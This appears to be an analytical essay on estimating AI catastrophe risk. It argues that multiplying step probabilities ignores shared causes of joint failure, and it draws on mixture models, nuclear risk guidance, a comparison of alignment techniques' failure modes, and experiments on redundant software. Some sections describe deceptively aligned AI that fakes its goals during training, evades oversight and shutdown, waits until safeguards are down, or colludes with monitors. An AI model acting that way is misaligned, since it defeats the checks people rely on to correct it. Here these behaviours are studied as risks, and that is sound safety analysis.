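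A small product doesn't prove that anyone has committed the fallacy, though. Arbital grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and finds the likelier error in the later stages. Both can be true at once if there were two kinds of candidate Trump might have been. Suppose there was a 3% chance that he was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.95, and a 97% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.3. His chance of passing all six was then

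0.03 × 0.95⁶ + 0.97 × 0.3⁶ = 0.023,

which is close to Silver's figure. But passing four stages would have raised the probability that he was strong from 3% to 76%, and his chance of passing the last two would have been about 70%, close to the markets' figure. Silver's total could have been about right even though his numbers for the later stages were far too low.

### Whether the reviewer conditioned on earlier failures

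The reviewer knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he writes that he is "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He argues that even if people build misaligned agents and get no warning shots, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He contrasts this with Trump, who was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed the first three.

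If he did condition correctly, the 2.6% estimate stands. The chain rule is exact, so any mixture that represents the same beliefs must give the same answer. Suppose he thinks that alignment is hard with probability 0.25. In hard worlds, default alignment, deliberate alignment and shutdown fail with probabilities 0.9, 0.38 and 0.41. In easy worlds, they fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.06 and 0.21. Within each world type, the failures are independent. Default alignment then fails 30% of the time. When it does, deliberate alignment also fails 30% of the time, and when both fail, shutdown fails 40% of the time. These are the numbers in his chain, so the mixture also gives 2.6%.

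The steps in this example are strongly dependent. Across all futures, deliberate alignment fails only 14% of the time and shutdown fails 26% of the time, and multiplying the overall rates would give 0.8%. The reviewer's chain would already include the dependence, so raising his 2.6% to allow for it would count it twice.

Harms has some evidence that the reviewer did not condition correctly. Elsewhere in the review, the reviewer defends his low number by taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step from general experience instead of from the details of the case. Harms calls this exactly the mistake that the fallacy describes. By the fourth or fifth stage, the estimator should be imagining a particular and rather surprising set of worlds, and general experience provides little information about those.

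Harms also finds double counting between the two alignment stages. The reviewer is optimistic about deliberate alignment partly because developers can shape an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the behaviour they want. But by that stage they have already tried this and failed. Harms asks why the stages are separate, since they could be merged into one with a 91% chance of success. The product would stay the same, because the two stages' chances of failure multiply to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But the reviewer would then have to say outright that he is 91% sure somebody will align superintelligence in time, and he might not give so high a number if asked directly.

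In the default-alignment stage, the reviewer mentions only reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's comparisons of a model's answers guide its training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, argued that the reviewer used RLHF as shorthand for all the ordinary alignment methods now in use, which would make his 70% reasonable. Harms conceded that, if so, much of his own case against the 70% may fail. But if more methods count as ordinary, more have already failed by the time deliberate alignment is considered, which leaves fewer reasons to give that next stage another 70%.

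Harms's argument about shutdown is weaker. He points out that for a shutdown to happen, the AI system must be frightening, and people must notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Borrowing a line from the review, he notes that five conditions at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all being met. Replacing the reviewer's 60% with one in three would raise the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. But Harms multiplied the five probabilities as if they were independent, which they probably aren't. A more frightening system is easier to notice and gives governments more reason to band together. If each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of all five being met can be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are related, so 60% is possible.

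Another commenter objected that doom needs everything to go wrong, so survival needs only one thing to go right. That is true of the five stages, but some of the things that could go right depend on several conditions themselves. Shutdown, for example, needs all five of Harms's conditions.

None of this shows how the reviewer arrived at his numbers. He accepted a paraphrase in which every stage was conditional on the earlier ones, and he may have meant his numbers that way. But there is evidence of double counting, so it is worth working out how wrong 2.6% would be if the numbers for the middle stages were averages over all futures.

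### The same numbers as averages over worlds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the middle numbers are averages over a hard world with weight 0.25 and an easy world with weight 0.75.

| World type | Weight | Default alignment fails | Deliberate alignment fails | Shutdown fails | All three fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| Easy | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
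| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.144 |

The averages of the three steps match the reviewer's numbers, but the probability that all three fail together is 0.144 instead of 0.036. Multiplying by 0.72 for the first and last stages gives a total of 10.4%, four times the original estimate. The hard world accounts for 98% of this total.

Bayes' rule shows where the chain went wrong. After default and deliberate alignment have both failed, the probability of being in the hard world is

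(0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.2025 / 0.21 = 0.96.

The probability that shutdown fails should therefore be 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3, or about 0.69, not 0.4. Given only that default alignment has failed, the hard world has probability 0.75, so the probability that deliberate alignment fails should also be corrected, from 0.3 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The corrected chain is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.70 × 0.69 × 0.8, which again comes to 10.4%.

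The two sets of numbers also lead to different reactions to bad news. If powerful systems existed and ordinary training had clearly failed to align them, someone who kept the chain's later numbers would put the remaining risk at 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%, while someone who believed in the two worlds would put it at 0.70 × 0.69 × 0.8, or about 38%. The gap is similar to the one between Silver's 25% and the markets' 75%.

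The size of the increase depends on how much the worlds differ. If the three steps fail with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 in the hard world and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.35 in the easy one, the averages are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but the mixture gives only 4.3%. The world types are invented, so neither 4.3% nor 10.4% is a better estimate of the real risk than 2.6%. Both figures only illustrate how the total changes if someone's probabilities are averages over different types of world.

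So far the three steps have been independent within each world. We now add a common cause, with probability 0.5 in the hard world and 0.05 in the easy one, and keep each step's probability as it is in the table. The earlier common-cause formula then gives a probability of 0.628 that all three steps fail in the hard world and 0.051 in the easy one. This raises the total from 10.4% to 14.0%. About 70% of the increase comes from the easy world, where joint failure becomes 17 times as likely.

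| What the estimator assumes about the middle three steps | Total |
|---|---|
| The numbers are already conditional on earlier failures | 2.6% |
| Averages over the two worlds, steps independent within each | 10.4% |
| The same averages, with the common causes added | 14.0% |
| The same averages, with any dependence at all within each world | 9% to 18% |
| Only the averages, with no world types and any dependence | 0 to 21.6% |

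If the numbers for the hard and easy worlds are right, the total can't be 2.6%, because no pattern of dependence within the two worlds can bring it below 9%. Separating the world types therefore corrects most of the error in this example, but it doesn't determine whether the total is 10.4% or 14.0%.

Nuclear engineers have a rule of thumb for unmodelled dependence. NUREG-1855 (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessment, recommends a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence. Analysts must study the dependence between those errors in detail before using a lower number to dismiss a sequence. The minimum partly covers links that the analysts left out, such as an operator falling ill during the accident. An estimator of AI risk can't borrow the nuclear figure, but could similarly distrust any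 very small product of probabilities until someone has looked for shared causes.

### Errors that survive in a mixture

The easiest way to lose the benefit of a mixture is to average each step over the worlds and then multiply the averages. With the two worlds above, this gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 for the middle steps, and the total is 2.6% again, even though the estimator described a hard world and an easy one.

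Risk analysts call this mistake neglecting the state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when they use the same data to estimate the probabilities of several events. Suppose a plant has two valves of the same design, and engineers think the design fails either 0.1% or 1.9% of the time, with equal probability. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both valves fail. But both valves have the same failure rate, whichever it is, so the right calculation squares each possible rate first and then averages the results, which gives 1.81 in 10,000.

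Deng (2018) notes that putting average values into a risk model gives roughly the right average result when analysts leave this correlation out, and relates the question to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the squares is never below the square of the average. The NRC guidance tells analysts to include the correlation when they calculate the average risk, or to justify leaving it out.

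Copying the old step numbers into every world has the same effect. If default alignment, deliberate alignment and shutdown fail with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in both worlds, the total is 2.6% whatever the weights are. A subtler version changes only one step. Suppose the estimator has default alignment fail with probability 0.9 in hard worlds and 0.1 in easy ones, and leaves the other numbers alone. The total is still exactly 2.6%, although the estimate looks like a real mixture because the hard world comes out nine times as dangerous as the easy one. Between-world dependence requires at least two steps to vary with the world type. Letting deliberate alignment vary in the same way raises the total to 6.0%, and letting shutdown vary as well, with probability 0.7 in hard worlds and 0.3 in easy ones, raises it to 10.4%.

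Sometimes the estimator defines the worlds by their outcome. "Worlds where alignment fails" describes how two of the failure steps turn out, rather than the problem humanity faces. To weight these worlds, the estimator has to know how often default and deliberate alignment both fail. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives a weight of 0.09, and with shutdown at 0.4 the total returns to 2.6%. With the hard and easy numbers above, the weight should be 0.21 and the figure for shutdown 0.69. A safer definition would use technical difficulty, such as whether alignment methods that work on weaker systems keep working as systems get stronger.

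World types can also be too coarse to screen off the common causes. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, which estimates AI risk with a network of linked propositions instead of a single chain, has a toy example that shows how. In it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date, and there is a 60% chance that people have a strong incentive to build it. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it, or 56% overall. The essay adds that the incentive may also affect whether anyone deploys the system, but gives no numbers for this.

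Suppose the chances of deployment are also 0.9 with the incentive and 0.05 without it. An estimator who sorts futures only by whether AGI is feasible will multiply 0.56 by 0.56 in the feasible world and get 0.31. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.49. The estimate is too low because the estimator's definition of the world leaves out the incentive, which makes both building and deployment more likely. Somebody who has built such a system almost certainly had the incentive, and so will probably deploy it.

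An estimate that includes shared causes isn't necessarily high. The full network in *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* puts the risk from misaligned AGI at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Those results depend on both the probabilities its author chose for the propositions and how the network connects them.

### Missing routes and misleading ranges

A chain usually describes one route to catastrophe, so a mixture built from it may leave out the same alternatives in every world. Harms lists several that he thinks the five stages miss or handle badly. A small group could use an aligned system to commit an atrocity. One power-hungry system could threaten everybody even if the vast majority were aligned. People could also lose control gradually as competition forced them to hand over more and more. A chain also omits routes that nobody has thought of. The reviewer gave misuse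 a separate 8%, so leaving it out of the 2.6% figure for misalignment is not a mistake, but a reader would be wrong to take 2.6% as the whole risk from AI.

Suppose that other routes lead to catastrophe in 5% of the futures in which the listed steps do not. Including these routes raises the total risk in the two-world mixture from 10.4% to 14.8%, and the risk in the easy world from 0.2% to 5.2%. Changing the weights can't reveal that these routes were left out. An estimator could put all the weight on the easy world and report 0.2% as the most optimistic figure possible, even though no world has a risk below 5%.

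To prevent a related mistake, the NRC guidance lets analysts drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of a hazard's total risk only if all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. Without the 5% limit, analysts could divide a serious scenario into pieces and dismiss each piece as negligible. Someone estimating AI risk could make the same mistake by judging each alternative route too unlikely to include.

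Adding the probabilities of routes without accounting for overlap can make an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* names this error. If ten routes each have a probability of 5% and no two can happen together, the chance that at least one happens is 50%. If they are independent, the chance is about 40%. If all ten depend on the same condition and always occur together, it is 5%. The routes need a joint estimate for the same reason the steps do.

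A mixture also produces a range that is easy to misread. In the two-world example, the risk is 41% in the hard world and 0.2% in the easy one, so an estimator might report "about 10%, with a range from 0.2% to 41%". That range shows how much the estimate would change if somebody discovered which world we live in, not how reliable any of the three numbers is. If the weight of the hard world could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the average could be anything from 4.3% to 20.5%. Dependence within the easy world could also raise the risk there from 0.2% to as much as 7.2%.

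The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: about the numbers in a model, about which model is right, and about what every model leaves out. Assigning weights to alternative models expresses only the second. The guidance adds that analysts usually choose one model and stay with it instead of assigning weights. World types improve on a single chain by expressing uncertainty about which model is right, but the range between them doesn't show whether a step was poorly judged or a route is missing.

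### A check for one world at a time

A mixture corrects a chain when the chain's numbers were averages over all futures, at least two steps vary with the world type, and little dependence remains within each world type. Only the estimator can say whether the numbers were averages. The table of step probabilities shows whether the second condition holds. A simple check for the third is whether, within one world type, learning that step one failed would change the estimate for step two.

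With the common causes from the earlier example, learning that default alignment has failed raises the probability that deliberate alignment fails from 0.90 to 0.91 in the hard world, but from 0.10 to 0.53 in the easy world. Failure is expected in the hard world, so it carries little information. In the easy world it is surprising, and some of its possible causes would also stop the next safeguard from working. An estimator should therefore start with the world that looks safest, particularly if it has most of the weight.

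If the answer is yes, the estimator can use the changed number. Once default and deliberate alignment have both failed in the easy world, shutdown fails with probability 0.96 instead of 0.3. The product 0.1 × 0.53 × 0.96 is 0.051, the same as the common-cause formula gave. Alternatively, the estimator can split the easy world by whether the common cause is present, if somebody can separately judge how likely that cause is. With more than two steps, the estimator has to repeat the question for each one, assuming that all the earlier steps have failed.

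The check relies on the same imagination that failed in Silver's forecast. Someone asked to suppose that an easy world has gone wrong may still leave the next number at 0.1. Asking for the cause first probably helps. For example, default alignment may have failed in a world where alignment is easy because the company was in too much of a hurry to test its systems properly. Such a company may also not adopt better methods, even if they exist, and may be slow to shut a system down.

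## Causes of joint failure that operate inside one world type

In an easy world, haste at an AI company can cause several safeguards to fail. One way to find other shared causes is to list the conditions that would defeat each safeguard and look for any that appear on more than one list.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for methods of aligning AI systems. They start from defence in depth, the principle of stacking redundant protections, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both invoke. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent. If they always failed together, ten would be no better than one. The techniques they compared are:

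- Human feedback (RLHF): people compare a model's answers.
- AI feedback: another AI system judges the answers, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
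- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers train those systems on the combined result.

A condition is a failure mode of a technique if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it. For each of seven such conditions, Dung and Mai marked each technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear. They justified each mark by reasoning about how the technique works. They ran no experiments and gave no probabilities.

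| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |
| Extreme or abrupt capability gains | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deception early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
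| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers will not or cannot pay for safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

Dangerous generalisation, the most widely shared failure mode, occurs when a system behaves well in situations like those in its training but differently elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas.

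AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes. Human feedback has all but collusion, which it avoids only because no second AI system is involved. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the common practice of training a model on a huge body of text and then adjusting it with feedback. Scientist AI differs most from the other techniques, and its only clear failure mode is the cost of safety. Of the 21 pairs of techniques, 16 share at least one failure mode, and the other five all include Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

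The paper's text describes three possible vulnerabilities that its table does not count. The text calls extreme capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks that pairing as unclear. According to the text, iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. Counting all three would raise the number of vulnerable pairings from 27 to 30 out of 49 and give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two. It would not change the overlap among the three cheap feedback techniques.

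Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many failure modes are plausibly shared, and that relying only on those three techniques carries a high risk. They call the analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

All seven techniques belong to the alignment step. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently. Their study is therefore more informative about whether default and deliberate alignment, the two alignment stages in the 2.6% chain, would fail together than about whether oversight or shutdown would fail with them. Of the seven techniques, human feedback is the ordinary method, and the other six are among those developers might try next. If human feedback failed because of early deception, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering would also be at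 risk, while debate might still work.

### What shared failure modes leave open

An analysis like this can identify causes that several safeguards share, but it can't determine how probable joint failure is. Suppose two techniques each fail 10% of the time, and both are vulnerable to a condition that has a 10% chance of arising. If each fails in 20% of the cases where the condition arises, and they are otherwise independent, both fail 1.1% of the time, barely more than the 1% obtained by multiplying their failure rates. If each fails in 90% of those cases, both fail 8.1% of the time. The table would look the same either way, because 20% and 90% are both a "non-negligible" chance of failure.

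The share of vulnerable pairings, 27 out of 49, doesn't measure correlation, because Dung and Mai deliberately chose general failure modes, which are more likely to affect many techniques, and left out those specific to one family. For example, they left out a failure mode specific to debate, which also fails if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths.

Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same item in the table for different reasons. Human feedback fails when a system becomes too capable for people to judge, however slowly it got there. Weak-to-strong generalisation fails when a new generation of systems is too far ahead of the previous one to be supervised by it. Slow progress to a very high level of capability could therefore make human feedback fail while weak-to-strong generalisation still works.

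The opposite mistake is to treat separate items as separate causes. A system that deceives its developers might also be willing to collude with another system. If so, debate could fail through collusion in the same futures where representation engineering fails through deception, and combining the two methods would protect less than the table suggests.

### Unwillingness to pay for safety

Making a system safe often reduces its performance or takes extra time or money, which AI researchers call a safety tax. Unwillingness to pay this tax clearly defeats only two techniques in the table, the fewest of any failure mode. Those two have a high safety tax and little else in common with the low-tax techniques. If developers reject both of them, and debate as well, because of the tax, the four remaining techniques are all vulnerable to both early deception and dangerous generalisation. Unwillingness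 to pay therefore makes joint failure more likely, partly by removing safeguards that would have failed for different reasons from the rest.

Incentives to build and use AI also affect steps outside alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban on dangerous research is hard to achieve because AI development is a race in which each developer can win large rewards while everyone shares the risk. These incentives also weaken oversight, because developers may be able to gain a lot of power by giving up a little control. Once an economy depends on AI systems, shutting them down costs more.

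Suppose that in a hard world governments and companies are willing to pay for safety with probability 0.4. When they are willing, attempts at a ban fail with probability 0.5, alignment with probability 0.5 and oversight with probability 0.2. When they are unwilling, the figures are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Across the whole hard world, the three steps fail with probabilities 0.77, 0.74 and 0.56, which multiply to 0.32. The correct figure is

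0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.43.

Every future in this calculation has the same level of alignment difficulty, so sorting by difficulty would not have revealed the error.

Developers' unwillingness to do more for safety could have a smaller effect in an easy world. If "easy" means that methods requiring little effort are enough, alignment will succeed even if no one is willing to do more, so unwillingness can't make alignment and oversight fail together. If it means only that good methods exist, developers can still decline to use them.

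### Abrupt capability gains

A sudden jump in capability can make alignment training and oversight fail at the same time. Training can fail because the supervisor, whether a person or an older AI system, no longer understands what it is judging. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to advance unevenly, with periods when a new capability exists but the technology to control it does not. A larger jump would probably make such a period more dangerous.

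A sudden jump in capability also leaves less time for a political response. Small accidents are likely but rarely persuade people that a ban is needed, and the very large ones that would are much less likely. A gradual increase in capability allows time for medium-sized accidents to happen and alarm people. If systems go from harmless to extremely powerful within months, attempts at a ban may fail for lack of such an accident. These are the same futures in which alignment training and monitoring are out of date.

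This cause is also linked to the technical plateau. One way to overcome the scientific barriers is for AI systems to improve AI systems, with each gain speeding up the next. An estimator who assumes that the technical plateau has failed should therefore consider fast progress somewhat more likely and raise the failure probabilities of the later steps to match.

### Deception

A deceptively aligned system pretends to share people's goals during training so that its developers will not change it, and the training then appears to have worked. The same pretence can defeat oversight, which has to detect the system's real goals. It can also defeat shutdown, because nobody has a reason to switch off a system that seems well behaved, and it can prevent the early accidents that might have led to a ban.

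According to Dung and Mai, representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its capabilities, so a model that became deceptive earlier might already be able to mislead its developers. Debate may do better because each system has a reason to expose the other's lies, unless the two collude.

An AI system that seeks out weaknesses also undermines the usual calculation for redundant safeguards. Suppose two safeguards are each down 10% of the time, independently. An accident at a random moment gets past both with probability 0.01. But a system that can see when both are down can wait for such a moment, and the chance of at least one over 200 separate occasions is 87%. Because the system chooses when to act, both safeguards can be down when it does, even though they still fail independently of each other.

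*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post that defends layered safety, concedes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break every layer of defence at once, but argues that the system will not know exactly which defences are in place. In its example, a system that knows nothing about the defences has a 1% chance of success whenever it acts. If it can see just one of them, it can wait until that one is down, and its chance rises to 10%. Secrecy therefore helps only to the extent that the defences can be hidden from a system that may have read published safety research or helped to write the monitoring software.

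### A single supplier

Developers can use one AI model to do a task, another to judge the result and a third to watch for misbehaviour. If all three come from the same model family, they may share a flaw from the original training. In some AI feedback experiments, the model in training and the model that judges it already have the same starting point. The same blind spot could then cause both alignment and oversight to fail, because the judge would reward the wrong behaviour and the monitor would not recognise it.

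*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, warns against assuming that redundant components are independent. It cites evidence that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Near-copies of a model might also collude more easily, though models can share a blind spot without colluding.

Models from different families can still fail together if one organisation chooses them all. The same managers may set the training deadline, decide what counts as a passed test, and judge whether an alarming result justifies a shutdown. A mistaken belief that the system is safe would affect all three decisions. An outside evaluator helps to the extent that its methods, information and incentives differ from the organisation's.

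### Which division removes which cause

Dividing futures into world types screens off a common cause if that cause hardly varies within each type. The table compares the two main ways of dividing them, by alignment difficulty and by political will, as in Greenblatt's plans.

| Common cause | Steps it can affect | Sorted by alignment difficulty | Sorted by political will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty itself | Alignment, oversight | Fixed | Free to vary |
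| Unwillingness to pay | Ban, alignment, oversight, shutdown | Free to vary | Mostly fixed |
| Abrupt capability gains | Ban, alignment, oversight | Free to vary | Partly fixed |
| Deception | Ban, alignment, oversight, shutdown | Partly fixed | Free to vary |
| Single supplier | Alignment, oversight, shutdown | Free to vary | Mostly free to vary |

Sorting worlds by how hard alignment is removes difficulty as a common cause of failure within each type. It may also remove part of the effect of deception, since a strong tendency to deceive is one of the things that would make alignment hard. Political will and the speed of development still vary within a type, so the easy type includes both worlds where people develop AI carefully over decades and worlds where they race recklessly.

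Grouping worlds by political will removes most of the variation in willingness to invest in safety, though companies under the same government may still differ. It also partly fixes the speed of AI development, because a plan with ten years of controlled development leaves less room for a race. A scientific discovery could still produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and the difficulty of alignment and the extent of AI deception can still vary. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of alignment failure and oversight failure within Plan D is therefore using averages over futures where both alignment and oversight are easy and futures where both are nearly hopeless.

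Sorting by both features would handle more of the causes than either does alone, but would still do little about a single supplier.

Even a premise about difficulty can leave the world type very mixed. Cappelen and colleagues mention a similar calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report estimates the risk from power-seeking AI with a chain of six premises. One is roughly that alignment is hard, and the next is that misaligned systems do very large-scale damage. For the chain to work, "hard" has to mean that at least one powerful system is misaligned. Other powerful systems may still be aligned, and people may or may not have been alerted to the danger by earlier accidents, known as warning shots. The premise about damage must therefore cover several different situations. The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

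| Situation when alignment is hard | Weight | Large-scale damage | Containment fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems also exist and help with defence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Warning shots have led to a strong response | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| A misaligned system appears too suddenly for a response | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Misaligned systems spread slowly and widely | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
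| Weighted average | | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The probability that large-scale damage occurs and containment fails is 0.27, compared with 0.19 if the average probabilities of the two are multiplied. The product is too low because large-scale damage is evidence that no aligned systems were there to prevent it and that no warning had prompted a strong response. Given such damage, the combined probability of the two most dangerous situations rises from 0.4 to 0.69, and the probability that containment fails rises from 0.39 to 0.57.

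### When a working safeguard prevents a ban

Dependence can also run in the other direction, with success at one layer making failure at another more likely. In what Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, a safety technology saves a city in 2030, which prevents the accident that would have led to a ban.

Let t be the probability that the early safeguard fails. The covariance between its failure and the failure of attempts at a ban is

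t × (1 − t) × (chance the ban fails after an accident − chance it fails without one).

If accidents make bans more likely, the last bracket is negative, and so is the covariance. With the earlier figures, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.95) = −0.075, which is the difference between the true value of 0.325 and the 0.4 obtained by multiplication.

How negative the dependence is depends on how reliably accidents lead to bans. An accident could convince people that the threat is real and give rival governments an obvious point to agree on. Cappelen and colleagues think the accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on something a small adjustment would fix. One precedent they give is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them, and none of the precedents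 has held back a technology for a thousand years.

Their suggestion that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban also weakens the scenario, because the city's escape in 2030 is a near-accident. If the public learned how close the city had come to destruction, the safeguard's success might hardly reduce the chance of a ban.

In the Crucial Scenario the 2030 safeguard works, so the steps that lead to catastrophe are a failure to ban further development and the failure of the 2040 safeguards. What the 2030 result implies for 2040 determines whether these two failures are dependent. In each row below, attempts at a ban fail 80% of the time and the 2040 safeguards fail half the time, so multiplying the two probabilities always gives 0.40.

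| What success in 2030 implies for 2040 | 2040 safeguards fail after success in 2030 | 2040 safeguards fail after failure in 2030 | No ban and 2040 safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology is generally good | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Developers feel free to build more dangerous systems | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.415 |

Cappelen and colleagues give some reason to expect the last of these. They argue that safety is unstable, because researchers whose systems are safe will keep making them more powerful. The same early success could then prevent a ban and lead to systems that later safeguards can't control. The Crucial Scenario is a clear case of negative dependence between an early safeguard and a ban, but it doesn't show that multiplying the steps to doom gives too high a figure.

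Sorting worlds by difficulty cannot remove this link, because the outcome of one step affects another even in equally difficult worlds. Sorting them by political will might distort the link, since the accident may have created that will.

### The cost of richer world types

A defender of mixture estimates can reply that world types can be made finer. If willingness to pay causes joint failure in the hard world, the estimator can split that world by willingness to pay and multiply the failure probabilities within each part. In the earlier example, this replaces 0.32 with the correct 0.43. Perhaps a few conditions, such as the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment, determine most of what happens to every safeguard, in which case a handful of world types would be enough.

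The reply is right in principle, but the number of judgements grows quickly as features are added. Suppose an estimator sorts futures by five two-valued features: difficulty, willingness to pay, speed, deception and whether the safeguards have a single supplier. That makes 32 world types, so an estimate with four failure steps needs 31 independent weights and 128 step probabilities. A complete joint distribution for the four steps needs only 15 independent numbers, and a premise chain needs four.

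Dependence also affects the weights assigned to world types. Suppose unwillingness to pay, abrupt gains and early deception each have probability 0.3. If they are independent, the world type with all three has a weight of 0.027. If they always occur together, its weight is 0.3. With a 0.8 probability of catastrophe, that world type contributes about 2 percentage points to the total in the first case and 24 in the second. The three conditions probably aren't independent, since a race encourages companies both to spend less on safety and to push capabilities faster.

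There are no past transitions to powerful AI from which to estimate these weights, and uncertainty about even one extra weight can change the result more than the dependence it was meant to correct. If the probability of unwillingness in the hard world could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance that the ban, alignment and oversight all fail there could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.56. That range is more than twice as wide as the gap between 0.32 and 0.43. An extra division is worth making when there is evidence about its weight, such as how much companies now spend on safety or how many of their monitors come from the same model family as the systems they monitor.

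## Experiments on whether failures stay correlated once difficulty is fixed

Software engineers can test whether separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. Nobody can test alignment and oversight this way, because the arrival of powerful AI can't be rerun. The question matters in practice for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer is used. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

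### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

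The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was much larger for failures involving more versions.

| Versions failing on the same input | Expected if independent | Observed |
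|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 126 | 551 |
| Exactly 3 | 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 or more | 0.001 | 361 |

Someone who multiplies the probabilities of four failure steps relies on independence as heavily as the last row does.

Studying at the same university doesn't explain the overlap. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them, although the California version failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

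Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of two programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. Advocates of N-version programming had objected that the students' development process was too casual. In response, Knight and Leveson cite a later NASA study, with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, that also rejected independence.

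Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, roughly 17 times lower than a single version's rate. If the versions had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been more than 600 times lower than a single version's.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Their statistical test can't confirm this, because it uses a single failure probability for each version, whatever the input. It shows that failures are correlated when all inputs are pooled, which is comparable to finding that alignment and oversight are correlated across all futures.

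### How independent programs can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided the mathematics of this explanation. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. A difficult input has a high t(x). Now choose two programs independently. On a given input, both fail with probability t(x)², so over all inputs

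P(both fail) = average of t² = (average of t)² + variance of t.

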